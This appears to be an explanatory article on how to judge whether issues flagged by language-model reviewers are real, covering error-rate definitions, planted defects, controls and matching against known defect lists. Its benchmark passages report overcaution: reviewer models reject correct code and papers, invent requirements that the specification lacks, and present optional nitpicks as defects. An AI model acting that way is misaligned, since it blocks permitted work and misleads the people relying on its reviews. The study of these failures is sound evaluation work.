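# Judging whether issues flagged by language-model reviewers are real

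## What "real" means for a flagged issue, and what a false-positive rate counts

Language models now review software, hardware designs, scientific papers, mathematical proofs and the work of other language models. The reviewer reads an *artifact*, meaning whatever is under review, and returns *findings*, which are separate claims that something in the artifact is wrong. *Adjudication* means deciding which findings are real. Every published error rate for a reviewer depends on adjudication by a person, a test suite or another model.

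The sorting takes more care than one might expect. The function below is a shortened version of one that ChatGPT wrote. It should open a file for a caller and refuse any file outside the directory `/safedir`. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave the original function to CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to critique code.

```python
import os

def get_file(path):
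    safe = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith(safe):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full, "r")
```

Suppose that a reviewer returns three findings:

- The check compares characters, not directories, so `/safedir_old/keys.txt` gets through.
- The `"r"` in the last line is redundant, because `open` reads by default.
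- A caller can escape with `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, because the function never resolves the `..`.

The finding about similar directory names comes from CriticGPT; the other two are made up for this example. The finding about directory names is true and serious, because the check exists to keep callers out of other directories. The one about `"r"` is also true, but too minor to spend time on. The one about `..` is false, though it may sound the most alarming. `os.path.abspath` collapses the path to `/etc/passwd` before the comparison, and the function then refuses it.

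### Three questions in one

Asking whether a flagged issue is real can mean asking whether its factual claim is true, whether the behaviour violates a requirement, or whether the problem is worth fixing. For many findings, it matters a lot which question an adjudicator has in mind. It hardly matters for the directory-name finding, where the answer to all three is yes, or for the `..` finding, whose factual claim is false.

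CriticGPT also flagged the original function for opening files only for reading, which ignores callers who might want to write. The function does do this, but the task description didn't mention writing. CriticGPT also warned about symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point somewhere else. A link inside `/safedir` can lead to a file outside it, and the check will not detect this. Whether that breaks the requirement depends on whether such a file counts as "outside", which the brief task description doesn't specify. Two adjudicators could therefore agree on every fact about this code and still disagree about whether the flagged issues are real.

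Reviewers often describe the code accurately but are wrong about what is required of it. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested language models as reviewers of register-transfer level code, which engineers write to describe digital circuits. The models rejected correct modules for breaking latency, reset-style or coding-convention rules that the specification did not contain. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of code review over several rounds, describes a related problem in which models present optional improvements as defects when evidence is thin.

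Companies that run code checkers at scale tend to care most about whether a finding is worth fixing. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) call an issue an "effective false positive" if developers see it and take no positive action. By that definition a true finding can be a false positive. Google's online software-engineering book gives the example of a developer who leaves a real fault alone because they don't understand it. A mistaken warning can also lead a developer to improve the code, in which case it isn't an effective false positive. For example, one of Google's Java checks warns about calls to `contains` on a hash table, on the assumption that the programmer meant to look up a key. Even if the programmer meant to look up a value, changing the call to the more explicit `containsValue` makes the code easier to read.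 *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) uses the term "pseudo false positive" for a correct test signal that an engineer rejects, and counts it against precision because the rejection measures friction.

None of these definitions is wrong, but they produce different numbers from the same findings. McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors who rated critiques to judge separately whether each one caught a particular bug, whether it contained a nitpick (a true finding too minor to act on) and whether it contained a "fake problem". They did not think a single score could capture what was good and bad about, for example, a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim and one that contains only two minor quibbles.

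### Precision, recall and the false-rejection rate

With verdicts in hand, three ratios do most of the work.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real findings}}{\text{all findings}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real defects that the reviewer found}}{\text{all real defects in the artifacts}}$$

$$\text{false-rejection rate} = \frac{\text{correct artifacts that the reviewer called defective}}{\text{all correct artifacts}}$$

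For the Python function, the reviewer's precision is two in three if the adjudicator judges only whether the issues are true, and one in three if the adjudicator judges them by requirements or by worth.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because its denominator includes defects that nobody has noticed. *Harden and Catch* notes that a team can measure the precision of software tests directly but can only estimate their recall, for instance by deliberately adding faults to the code. The paper proposes setting a minimum precision and then raising recall as far as possible. A minimum of 0.8 allows at most one false positive for every four true positives.

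The false-rejection rate requires a count of *true negatives*, the occasions on which the reviewer could have raised a false alarm and did not. Ordinary review does not supply this count. A test for a disease gives one answer per patient, so the healthy patients with a negative result are easy to count. *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*, a systematic review, defines specificity as the proportion of negatives that a test identifies correctly, and the false-positive rate as one minus specificity. A code reviewer, however, can write any number of findings about any part of the file. To number the false findings it did not make about the eight lines above, one could count lines, expressions or conceivable complaints, and each choice would give a different rate. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*,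 describe the same problem in tasks such as marking phrases in a text. Without a well-defined number of negatives, researchers use precision and recall instead, and they cannot use kappa, a measure of agreement between judges that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

There are two ways to make sure an evaluation has true negatives. One is to ask for a single verdict per artifact, correct or buggy, and include some artifacts that are correct. The other is to give the model a fixed set of reports and ask which are false alarms. In one task from *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), a system writes tests to expose bugs, and there are no true negatives because every method in the test set contains a bug. In another, the system sorts existing bug reports into real bugs and false alarms, and a true negative is a false alarm that the system recognises.

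Asking for one verdict per artifact can credit a reviewer for a wrong finding. Mahmud found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty asynchronous reset, but both blamed a language construct that is legal and never mentioned the reset. Counting by module scores both models as correct, even though their findings were wrong. The gap between counting by module and counting by finding is small for strong reviewers, but Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model that Mahmud tested, flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained the defect in only 41%.

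### One reviewer, two false-positive rates

"False-positive rate" can mean the share of findings that are false, which is one minus precision, or the share of correct artifacts that the reviewer rejects. Statisticians call the first quantity the false discovery rate, and *NBBt-test*, a paper on gene-expression data, writes precision as one minus that rate. Papers on bug detection do not always separate the two meanings. *Learning Off-By-One Mistakes* (2021) says that a model with low precision has a high false-positive rate, which follows only under the first meaning.

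The share of a reviewer's flags that are false depends on the proportion of buggy modules in the batch, as well as on its false-rejection rate, the share of correct modules it flags. Suppose a reviewer flags 95% of buggy modules and 20% of correct ones. Given 100 modules of each kind, it raises 95 justified flags and 20 false ones, so 17% of its flags are false. Given 100 buggy modules and 900 correct ones, it still raises 95 justified flags but also 180 false ones, so 65% of its flags are false. To bring that share back down to 17% in the larger batch, it would have to flag only 20 of the 900 correct modules, about 2%.

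In general, if a fraction $b$ of the artifacts are buggy, the reviewer flags a fraction $r$ of the buggy ones, and $f$ is its false-rejection rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are false} = \frac{(1-b)\,f}{(1-b)\,f + b\,r}$$

The share of flags that are wrong rises as bugs become rarer. If one module in a hundred were buggy, about 95% of the example reviewer's flags would be wrong.

The numbers in the example are plausible. Mahmud gave 12 models 114 pairs of modules, one buggy and one correct in each pair. Together, the models flagged 1,309 of 1,368 buggy modules (96%) and 325 of 1,368 correct ones (24%), so about one flag in five was false. If the same rates held with nine correct modules for every buggy one, more than two in three flags would be false. The rates might not hold, since Mahmud also found that longer designs with several blocks drew the most false rejections, and a working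 team's correct code may be longer than a benchmark's. Still, the share of false flags on a half-buggy test set is of very little use to a team until someone adjusts it for how common bugs are in the team's own code.

### Jin and Chen's study, and labels that run the other way

Even a reader who knows both meanings can misread a false-positive rate, because papers differ in which class they call positive. Mahmud treats "buggy" as the positive class, so a false positive is a correct module that the reviewer rejects. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) treats "correct" as the positive class, so a false positive is a buggy program that the model accepts, and a false negative is a correct program that it rejects.

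Jin and Chen's study is one of the clearer demonstrations that models reject correct code too often. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired a correct solution to each task with a buggy one. Five models were given the task description and one program, and judged whether the program met the description without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for a corrected program as well.

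GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs and 35.9% of the correct MBPP programs with the bare prompt. With the fullest prompt, it rejected 73.2% and 87.9%. Its false rejections on MBPP rose from 184 to 451, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to nearly zero. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs with the bare prompt and 62.3% with the fullest.

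The reversed labels are most misleading in a case like GPT-4o on MBPP with the explanation prompt. The model rejected 74.1% of the correct programs, but Jin and Chen's table lists a false-positive rate of 0.00%, which readers could wrongly take to mean "no false alarms".

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the explanations that came with false rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed an error in the program's logic, often without a checkable example. Another 14.1% added a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were only a small fraction. So the explanations mostly claimed faults that the programs did not have, rather than nitpicks that a more relaxed adjudicator would have let pass.

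Jin and Chen note that a task description can have more than one sensible reading and the benchmark's solution may follow only one of them, so a few of the "false" rejections may be defensible. Richer prompts did not hurt every model. Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks when it had to explain itself, though more when it also had to supply a fix. Jin and Chen's results also do not establish that explanations as such make reviewers worse, because the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. Mahmud found that weaker reviewers of hardware code made fewer false rejections when the reasoning came first, and that an instruction to reason after the verdict did not help. Some newer models also do much better, at least on Mahmud's modules, where false-rejection rates ran from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1.

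Abbreviations are as ambiguous as the full terms. In Mahmud's tables, FAR stands for "false acceptance rate", the share of buggy modules that a reviewer passes. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), it means "false alarm rate", the share of a reviewer's comments that are unrelated to the key issues in a fault report. That paper calculates the share for each proposed code change and then averages over the changes, so a change with one comment counts as much as a change with twenty. It also counts an accurate comment about some other problem as a false alarm.

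### What each source of a verdict can settle

That last rule is a choice about how to judge flagged issues, and every method of judging them involves such choices. *DeepBugs* (2018), which describes a learned bug detector, measures false positives by treating all the original code as correct, so a warning about a real bug already in that code counts as a false positive. According to *Long Term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Amazon uses developers' behaviour instead of a verdict, and when developers keep ignoring a rule's recommendations, either the rule raises false alarms or its advice is impossible to act on. The table shows what each of the main sources of a verdict can establish.

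| Source of the verdict | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defect | Whether the reviewer found that particular error | Whether the reviewer's other findings are real |
| Known defect | Whether the reviewer found a problem already on record | Whether a finding that is not on record is false or new |
| Expert | Truth, violation and worth, as a matter of judgement | Whom to believe when experts disagree |
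| Execution | Whether the behaviour occurs and whether it fails a test | Requirements without a test, and whether a fix is worthwhile |
| Maintainer | Whether the people responsible for the code want the change | Whether a finding that they ignored was false |
| Model judge | Any of the three questions, quickly and in bulk, as far as the judge is reliable | How often the judge is wrong |

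## Planting known defects in the material under review

A planted defect is an error that an experimenter deliberately adds to the material under review. The experimenter knows what the error is and where it is, so when a reviewer reports it, there is little dispute that the issue is real. The experimenter also knows how many defects were planted and can therefore calculate recall, the fraction of them that the reviewer found. This isn't possible in ordinary review, where the total number of defects is unknown.

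### How to run a planting study

It helps to start with artifacts in good condition, because any defects already there will complicate the count. Suppose one artifact is a repaired version of the file-opening function discussed earlier, in which the check compares whole directory names. The experimenter plants a defect by putting the old comparison back:

```python
# repaired check
if os.path.commonpath([safe, full]) != safe:

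# the same line with a planted defect
if not full.startswith(safe):
```

The experimenter then records where the defect is and why it is a defect, in this case because `/safedir_old/keys.txt` gets through. In the CriticGPT study, an early use of planting to train and test model reviewers, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to edit bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors then explained each bug in writing as if they had caught it in code review. The people who later rated critiques of the code could read these explanations. The raters agreed with each other more often about whether a critique had caught the described bug than about whether it contained nitpicks.

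Defects can be planted by hand or automatically. Mutation tools change code, for instance by swapping one operator for another, and language models can write errors too. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a model (Claude Opus 4.6, according to the run logs) plant five errors in each of 30 artifacts that the same model had generated. The artifacts were Python modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each error has a record with the original text, the altered text, the correct answer and a severity.

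The next step is to check that the defects aren't too easy to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) abandoned a first set of errors because they were so basic that the models' scores hit the ceiling, then planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. In the CriticGPT study, OpenAI asked contractors to confirm that a critic model missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. Although OpenAI didn't enforce this requirement strictly, it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

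A planted bug can also be easy to spot for the wrong reason, such as an edit that doesn't match the style of the surrounding code. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small classifiers did poorly, so the tampered code probably had no trivial giveaway.

If test bugs are selected because one model tends to miss them, that model and closely related ones will tend to score worse than they would on unscreened bugs. Much of the CriticGPT training data was adversarial to ChatGPT, and much of the rest was adversarial to an early version of CriticGPT. A comparison between reviewers is fairer when the bugs weren't screened against any of them.

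The experimenter should also keep some unmodified artifacts as controls, and run the reviewer on everything without letting it see the answers. Hiding the answers is harder when the reviewer is an agent that can open files. Song ran GPT-5.4 through a command-line agent that could read its working directory, and has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer files, but Song acknowledges that this doesn't rule out access.

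Finally, the experimenter compares the findings with the planted defects and counts the matches. A reviewer of the altered function scores a hit if it reports that similar directory names get through. If it also warns about symbolic links, that finding matches no planted defect, although it may well be right.

### Mills's estimate of the defects that nobody planted

Software testers were planting bugs decades before language models existed. The usual reference is Harlan Mills's 1972 IBM technical report, *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs*. As *Software Quality* describes his technique, one member of a test team plants a known number of faults and the others find as many faults as they can. Mills assumed that the testers would find the same share of the planted faults as of those already in the program.

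Let $S$ be the number of planted defects, $s$ the number of those that the reviewer found, and $n$ the number of native defects that it found. If the two shares are equal, the total number of native defects $N$ follows:

$$\frac{s}{S} = \frac{n}{N} \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{n\,S}{s}$$

Suppose an experimenter plants 20 defects and the reviewer finds 15 of them. The reviewer also returns 30 other findings, and an adjudicator judges them all to be real. The estimate is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 native defects, of which 10 are still undiscovered.

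Suppose that a stricter adjudicator rejects 10 of the same 30 findings as false. The estimate drops to 20 × 20 / 15, or about 27 native defects, with about 7 undiscovered, even though the code and the review have not changed. The experimenter does not have to adjudicate the planted defects, but the estimated number of native defects is proportional to the number of other findings that the adjudicator accepts.

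Small numbers make the estimate even less certain. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) treats Mills's method as a form of capture-recapture sampling, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations by tagging some animals and counting how many tagged ones are in the next catch. The paper shows how to calculate correct confidence limits for the result. For example, if a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is roughly 51% to 91%. If it also finds 30 native defects, that range alone puts the total number of native defects between about 33 and 59.

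Mills's method assumes that the same share of planted and native defects will be found. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports a test of this assumption on 17 Pascal programs written independently to do the same job. The experimenters produced 408 versions with one planted error each and measured how long each ran before failing. Both planted and native errors could be arbitrarily hard to locate, which gives the assumption some support, but the planted errors varied in difficulty. Whether a planted set resembles the native defects therefore depends on who plants them and how.

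If planted defects are easier to find than native ones, Mills's formula underestimates the total. In the example, a reviewer that finds 75% of the planted defects but only 50% of the native ones would have missed 30 native defects rather than the 10 the formula estimates.

### Planted defects can be harder or easier than natural ones

McAleese and colleagues compared their inserted bugs with bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. The ChatGPT bugs came from answers that a human rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch.

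That doesn't mean planted bugs are harder than natural bugs in general. A person had already noticed every natural bug in the comparison, so it left out the ones everybody overlooks. The contractors were also trying to fool a model when they planted theirs.

The study also gives a reason not to train and test a reviewer on the same kind of planted bug. Relative to ChatGPT, the version of CriticGPT that used reinforcement learning without a search over possible critiques did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out of its critiques many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

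Mahmud's results show that language models, by contrast, missed automatic mutants less often than real bugs. Of the 114 buggy hardware modules in the benchmark, 97 were failed attempts by language models to write a correct module, and engineers wrote the other 17 faults by hand. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant, made by changing a single operator or value in the correct module. Across these 42 designs, the 12 models made 504 judgements of real bugs and 504 of mutants. They missed the bug in 28 of the real-bug judgements (5.6%) and 9 of the mutant judgements (1.8%).

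Mahmud suggests that a mutant shows up as one odd token, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. Llama 3.3 70B missed far more bugs than any other model in the study, but the gap remains without it. The other 11 models missed 19 real bugs and 5 mutants, each out of 462 judgements. These numbers are small, and the judgements are not independent, since one awkward design can account for up to 12 misses. No single model's accuracy differed significantly between the two sets after correction for multiple tests. The better evidence is that ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than mutants.

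These figures can also be used to check Mills's formula, because the number of real bugs is known. The mutants serve as the planted defects and the real bugs as the native ones. The models caught 495 of 504 mutants and 476 of 504 real bugs, so the formula gives 476 × 504 / 495, or about 485 real bugs in total. That total is only 4% too low, but testers usually want to know how many bugs are left, and the formula gives 9 when 28 actually remain.

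Mahmud also reports that the false rejection rate barely changed between the two sets, at 22.0% with the real bugs and 20.6% with the mutants. This is expected because the correct module is the same in both sets and the reviewer sees one module at a time, so the kind of bug in the other module cannot affect its verdict on the correct one. The small difference is probably variation between runs.

### Findings that match nothing

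In Litvak's test, the best of 11 systems caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because different systems missed different errors. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors. These results measure only recall, since the papers already had problems of their own and nobody assessed whether the systems' other comments were right.

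There were many other comments. The last column below is calculated by dividing Litvak's figures, assuming that each caught error accounted for one finding.

| System | Findings | Planted errors caught | Caught per 100 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 512 | 71 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 704 | 66 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 227 | 52 | 23 |
| Reviewer3 | 125 | 30 | 24 |

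Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, caught the fewest errors of all 11 systems but the most per finding. A researcher can't tell from either ranking which system to trust, because neither accounts for whether the unmatched findings are real. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had about 638 unmatched findings. Its precision would be 9% if none of them were real and about 55% if half were.

A test that counts only planted errors also rewards long lists, because a reviewer can raise its score by flagging everything and is not penalised for it. Litvak notes that the more successful systems raised more issues in general, and McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the bug.

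Song penalises unmatched findings by counting every one as a false positive, including correct reports of defects that were in the artifact before the planting. Suppose an artifact contains five planted errors and four of these native defects. A reviewer returns ten findings, of which three match planted errors, four describe the native defects and three are false. Seven of the ten are real, but Song's rule gives a precision of 30%. Another reviewer reports the same three planted errors and the same three false findings, but misses every native defect. The rule gives this less useful reviewer a higher precision, 50%.

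Precision in Song's experiment ranged from 21% to 35% across ten ways of setting up the review. Song says that some of the findings that matched no planted defect may be real and that nobody checked them by hand, so these figures don't show that two-thirds or more of the findings were wrong. The artifacts were fresh model output, which was likely to contain defects besides the planted ones. Reviewers from other companies produced 1,995 "false positives" and labeled more than half of them major or critical.

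The figures may also overstate precision, because the matching can be too generous. A program gives a finding three points if it names the same line as a planted error, or one point if it is within five lines. Shared keywords add at most four points, and naming the same type of error adds one. Two points make a match, so a finding can match by naming the right line even if its complaint is wrong. The program may also have missed some matches in one run, because the keywords are in Korean, like the artifacts, and 20 of the 30 reviews by the model that had written the artifacts were in English.

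Song's recall comparisons depend on how findings are matched to planted errors, but not on how unmatched findings are handled. In the main comparison, the artifacts were reviewed by a fresh session of the model that had written them and by GPT-5.4. Together, their findings matched 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two sessions of the first model. The mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was much smaller and not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer.

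### What correct controls add

Testing reviewers on an artifact known to be correct answers some questions that planted defects leave open. If a reviewer calls the artifact defective, the reviewer is wrong, and nobody has to judge the individual findings.

Mahmud's matched pairs take this approach furthest. Both modules in a pair compile and share a specification, inputs and outputs, but only the correct one passes the design's simulation tests. An audit removed six pairs in which the simulator caused the failure. The reviewer gets the specification and one module, without file names or comments that hint at the answer, and either answers "correct" or "buggy" or abstains. Each design appears once as a correct module and once as a buggy one, so a high false-rejection rate can't be due to the correct modules coming from harder designs.

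Mahmud's results include 325 false rejections and 59 missed bugs, a ratio of 5.5 to one. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for 30 of the misses. The other 11 models together rejected 278 correct modules and missed 29 buggy ones, a ratio of nearly ten to one.

Without correct modules as controls, the test would have ranked some of these models in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 caught 112 of the 114 buggy modules and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 110, but GPT-4.1 also rejected 67 of the 114 correct modules, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected two. Mahmud's strictest measure counts a design only if the model is right about both its buggy and its correct module, so a reviewer that called everything buggy would score zero. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right about both on 108 designs and GPT-4.1 on 46.

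Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, saw a similar problem with code patches written by a GPT-5.4 agent. For a set of 32 patches, they gave GPT-4.1 an organised summary of the changes, the requirements and the work that might be missing, none of it independently checked. GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones.

Controls can also be mislabeled. "Correct" usually means that the artifact passed a set of tests, and Mahmud notes that a formal proof of equivalence would cover inputs that the tests don't. All 12 models disagreed with the label on one module in the benchmark. Mahmud traced this to a mismatch between the specification and the reference module, so the label may have been wrong.

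Controls also don't show which findings on the buggy artifacts are real. A reviewer can be right that a module is buggy and still add two false complaints. Running the reviewer on both the original and the altered version helps a little, because a finding that turns up on both can't be about the planted defect. The warning about symbolic links would turn up on both versions of the file-opening function, but someone would still have to decide whether it is a real problem or a habitual false alarm.

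Controls of this kind are also hard to find outside code. A hardware module can pass its simulation, but no comparable test would certify a psychology paper as free of defects.

### Planting an omission

Many important defects are omissions. In *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) analysed problem reports from large software projects and found that most errors that survived until late in development were omitted logic, where the code was less complex than the problem required. The pattern may hold for coding agents too. Guo and colleagues used each project's own tests to check 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported issues. In 76 of the 101 attempts that failed, the defect was an omission.

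An experimenter can plant an omission by deleting something necessary from an artifact that works. Guo and colleagues started with official reference patches and removed exactly one needed piece from each, which gave them 34 omissions of three kinds. The file-opening function shows the differences:

- Deleting `import os` removes a library that the function uses, so the first call crashes. Nine of the omissions were missing imports.
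- Keeping the line `def get_file(path):` but removing the working code beneath it leaves a function that exists and does nothing useful. Ten omissions were of this kind.
- Deleting the `if` and its `raise` leaves a function that opens any file at all. It runs without complaint, and no remaining line is wrong by itself. Fifteen omissions were missing branches like this one.

The experimenter knows what is missing in each case because they removed it. The study used 37 unmodified reference patches as controls.

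The missing branches were the hardest to notice. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of them and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, caught 7%. When the reviewer also received a note naming the missing piece, both models caught all 15. An empty note did not produce this gain. The note gives away the answer, so this experiment doesn't test whether a reviewer would think of the missing piece unaided. It does suggest that thinking of it is the hard part, since even the small model could recognise the problem once told.

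Deletion also made Litvak's test harder. Litvak removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis needed, and cut the sentence in another paper explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

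A missing sentence is harder to confirm as a defect than a missing branch in code. A test suite can confirm that the code needs the branch. For a paper, someone has to judge that the deleted information was necessary and doesn't appear elsewhere, perhaps in a table. Litvak spot-checked the planted errors but did not verify all 100 by hand, and says a few may be wrong. Some of the seven could be among them, although Litvak's claim that a careful reviewer would certainly have asked about the missing disclosures is hard to dispute.

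The omissions are also a problem for a proposal by Litvak that resembles Mills's estimator. Nobody knows how common each type of error is in published papers, and Litvak planted errors evenly across the types. Litvak's proposal for estimating the real mix is to run the best reviewers on ordinary papers, sort their findings by type, and scale up each type according to how often the reviewers catch planted errors of that type. If they catch one in ten, the estimate is ten times the number they found. Like Mills's estimator, this depends on adjudication, because false findings get multiplied along with real ones. It also fails when the reviewers catch none of a type, because there is then nothing to multiply, so Litvak doubts it would work yet.

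## Comparing findings with a list of known defects

Instead of planting defects, an evaluator can use records of defects that people have already reported in real software, such as users' bug reports, developers' fixes, and colleagues' criticisms of each other's code. The evaluator turns these records into a *reference list*, the set of defects that a study treats as known to be in its artifacts, and checks a reviewer's findings against it. Unlike planted defects, these occurred naturally, so the evaluator doesn't have to ask whether they are realistic. But the evaluator depends on the people who first found the defects, and they may have missed some and been wrong about others.

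### Where reference lists come from

Past repairs are one source of known defects. When developers change a function to fix a security vulnerability, the version before the change should contain the vulnerability. For *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) started from 2,751 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Repairs often change functions that were never defective, so they kept a function only if the repair changed nothing else or the public description singled it out. That left 903 functions. They then drew functions at random and read each one to confirm that it contained the defect. Ten of the 60 they read did not, because the repair had changed them incidentally or because they only called the faulty function. Without this check, about one entry in six would have been wrong, and reviewers that correctly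 found nothing in those functions would have been counted as missing a defect.

A list of known defects can also come from human reviewers' comments. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses the comments that people left on 350 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Kumar kept only pull requests with at least two substantive human comments, and dropped any where AI tools seemed to have written more than 30% of the comments. Such a list contains only what reviewers chose to mention, so it leaves out defects they overlooked and may include requests that were matters of taste.

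Failing tests can also supply a list of known defects, as in Mahmud's hardware benchmark. A failed test is enough to check a verdict on a whole module, but to check a single finding, someone must first work out which defect caused the failure.

A study can also compare the artifact with a better version. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model two solutions to the same programming task, one by a coding agent and one that the agent had never seen. The model wrote a review comment for each concern that the differences suggested, producing 882 comments on 339 agent-written solutions.

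Luo and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 pull requests that people had reviewed, using the merged version as the better one. Over three runs, it recovered an average of 81% of the 126 human comments without seeing them. This is a good result, but the conditions were favourable because the developers wrote the merged version after the reviewers had commented, so it often contains the changes they requested. In the main experiment, the comparison solution is an independent answer to the same task, so some of its differences from the agent's code may be design choices rather than corrections.

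Finally, experts can read the code and write the list themselves. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) includes a list of 136 issues in 50 pull requests. Greptile compiled the first version and Augment refined it; both companies sell code-review tools. Martian, which runs the benchmark, then removed one wrong entry and added severity ratings. The paper's authors include employees of all three companies, and the benchmark ranks Greptile's and Augment's products. The authors disclose this and say they audited the inherited data independently. They also observe that vendors who publish benchmarks consistently rank their own tools first.

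### How matching works, and how the rule changes the score

*Matching* means deciding whether a finding describes the same problem as an entry on the list. The evaluator breaks the review into separate claims, compares each claim's description and location with the listed defects, credits each defect at most once, and then decides what to call the claims left over. Every one of these steps can move the score. Suppose that the artifact is this made-up function, with line numbers added:

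```
1  def average(values):
2      total = 0
3      for v in values[1:]:
4          total = total + v
5      return total / len(values)
```

The reference list has two entries: the loop on line 3 skips the first value, and line 5 crashes if the list is empty. A reviewer's comments break down into five claims:

- Line 3: the loop starts at the second value, so the function never adds the first.
- Line 3: `average([4, 6])` returns 3 when it should return 5.
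- Line 2: the function crashes if the list is empty.
- Line 5: the function should divide by `len(values) - 1`.
- Line 4: the addition can fail if the list contains text.

Both claims about line 3 describe the same defect, one by its cause and the other by its effect. Merging them leaves four findings. (An evaluator who counted the repeat as a false alarm would get a lower precision under every rule below.)

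| Matching rule | Findings credited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, same line | Skipped value | 50% | 25% |
| Same problem, half credit if the line is wrong | Skipped value, half of empty list | 75% | 38% |
| Same problem, within three lines | Skipped value, empty list | 100% | 50% |
| Same line, any problem | Skipped value, divisor | 100% | 50% |

So recall for the same review can range from 50% to 100%. The last two rules also give identical scores but credit different findings. Allowing three lines of slack credits the finding about the empty list, which identifies a real problem but gives the wrong line. Ignoring the description credits the claim about the divisor, which is wrong because acting on it would make the function return the average of every value except the first. Song's matching program would also credit this claim, because it accepts any complaint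 on the right line.

Studies mostly use a finding's description to decide whether it matches a known defect. Liu and Böhme accept a finding only if its account of the root cause and the conditions that trigger the problem fits the CVE entry, the developers' explanation of the fix, and the fix itself. Kumar requires the finding to identify the same underlying issue as a human comment, in the same file or functional area, and to call for the same kind of change.

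Kumar then tries to match the leftover findings by a looser rule. A program scores how similar a finding's wording is to a human comment's, with 1 meaning identical. It adds 0.15 if both are about the same file, plus a bonus for nearby lines, and discards pairs that score below 0.30. Two comments on the same file therefore need a text similarity of only 0.15, and unrelated complaints about the same code may share enough vocabulary to reach that. Kumar chose 0.30 because no pair below it had passed human review in a small validation set. This suggests that the cut-off rarely discards good matches, but it doesn't show that the pairs above it are good.

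Liu and Böhme also checked for lucky matches by running each tool on the repaired version of every function, where a finding about the original defect should disappear. Their own tool, CREED, found 39 of the 50 known vulnerabilities, but in six of those cases it also gave a matching warning for the repaired function. A standard model with extended reasoning found 34 and gave matching warnings for eight of the repaired functions. Some repairs may have been incomplete, but the simpler explanation is that the tools sometimes give a stock warning about a certain kind of code and happen to be right.

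### What happens to findings that match nothing

In the example, the claim about text is true and the one about the divisor is false, but Song's rule would count both as false positives because neither matches an entry on the reference list.

Kumar has a language model sort findings into three groups. A finding is "confirmed" if a human reviewer raised the same issue, "plausible" if it is factually correct but no human raised it, and "fabricated" if it makes a false claim or refers to code that isn't there. The claim about text would be plausible, and the one about the divisor would be fabricated. Kumar's tables give the fabricated share as the false-positive rate, which ranged from 19% (GPT-4o) to 42% (Llama 3.3 70B) across the eight models tested. No model found more than 31% of the issues people raised, so the rates would have been much higher if every unmatched finding had counted as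 false.

In Liu and Böhme's results, CREED returned 310 findings, or about eight for each known vulnerability it found. If all the unmatched findings were false, its precision would be about 13%. Liu and Böhme treat that as a worst case, and they read the first finding on each of the 50 functions to see how far that estimate was from the true precision. Of these, 23 matched the list, 14 described real vulnerabilities that weren't on it, and 13 were false. Precision on these findings was therefore 74%, but it would be 46% if only matches to the list counted as correct.

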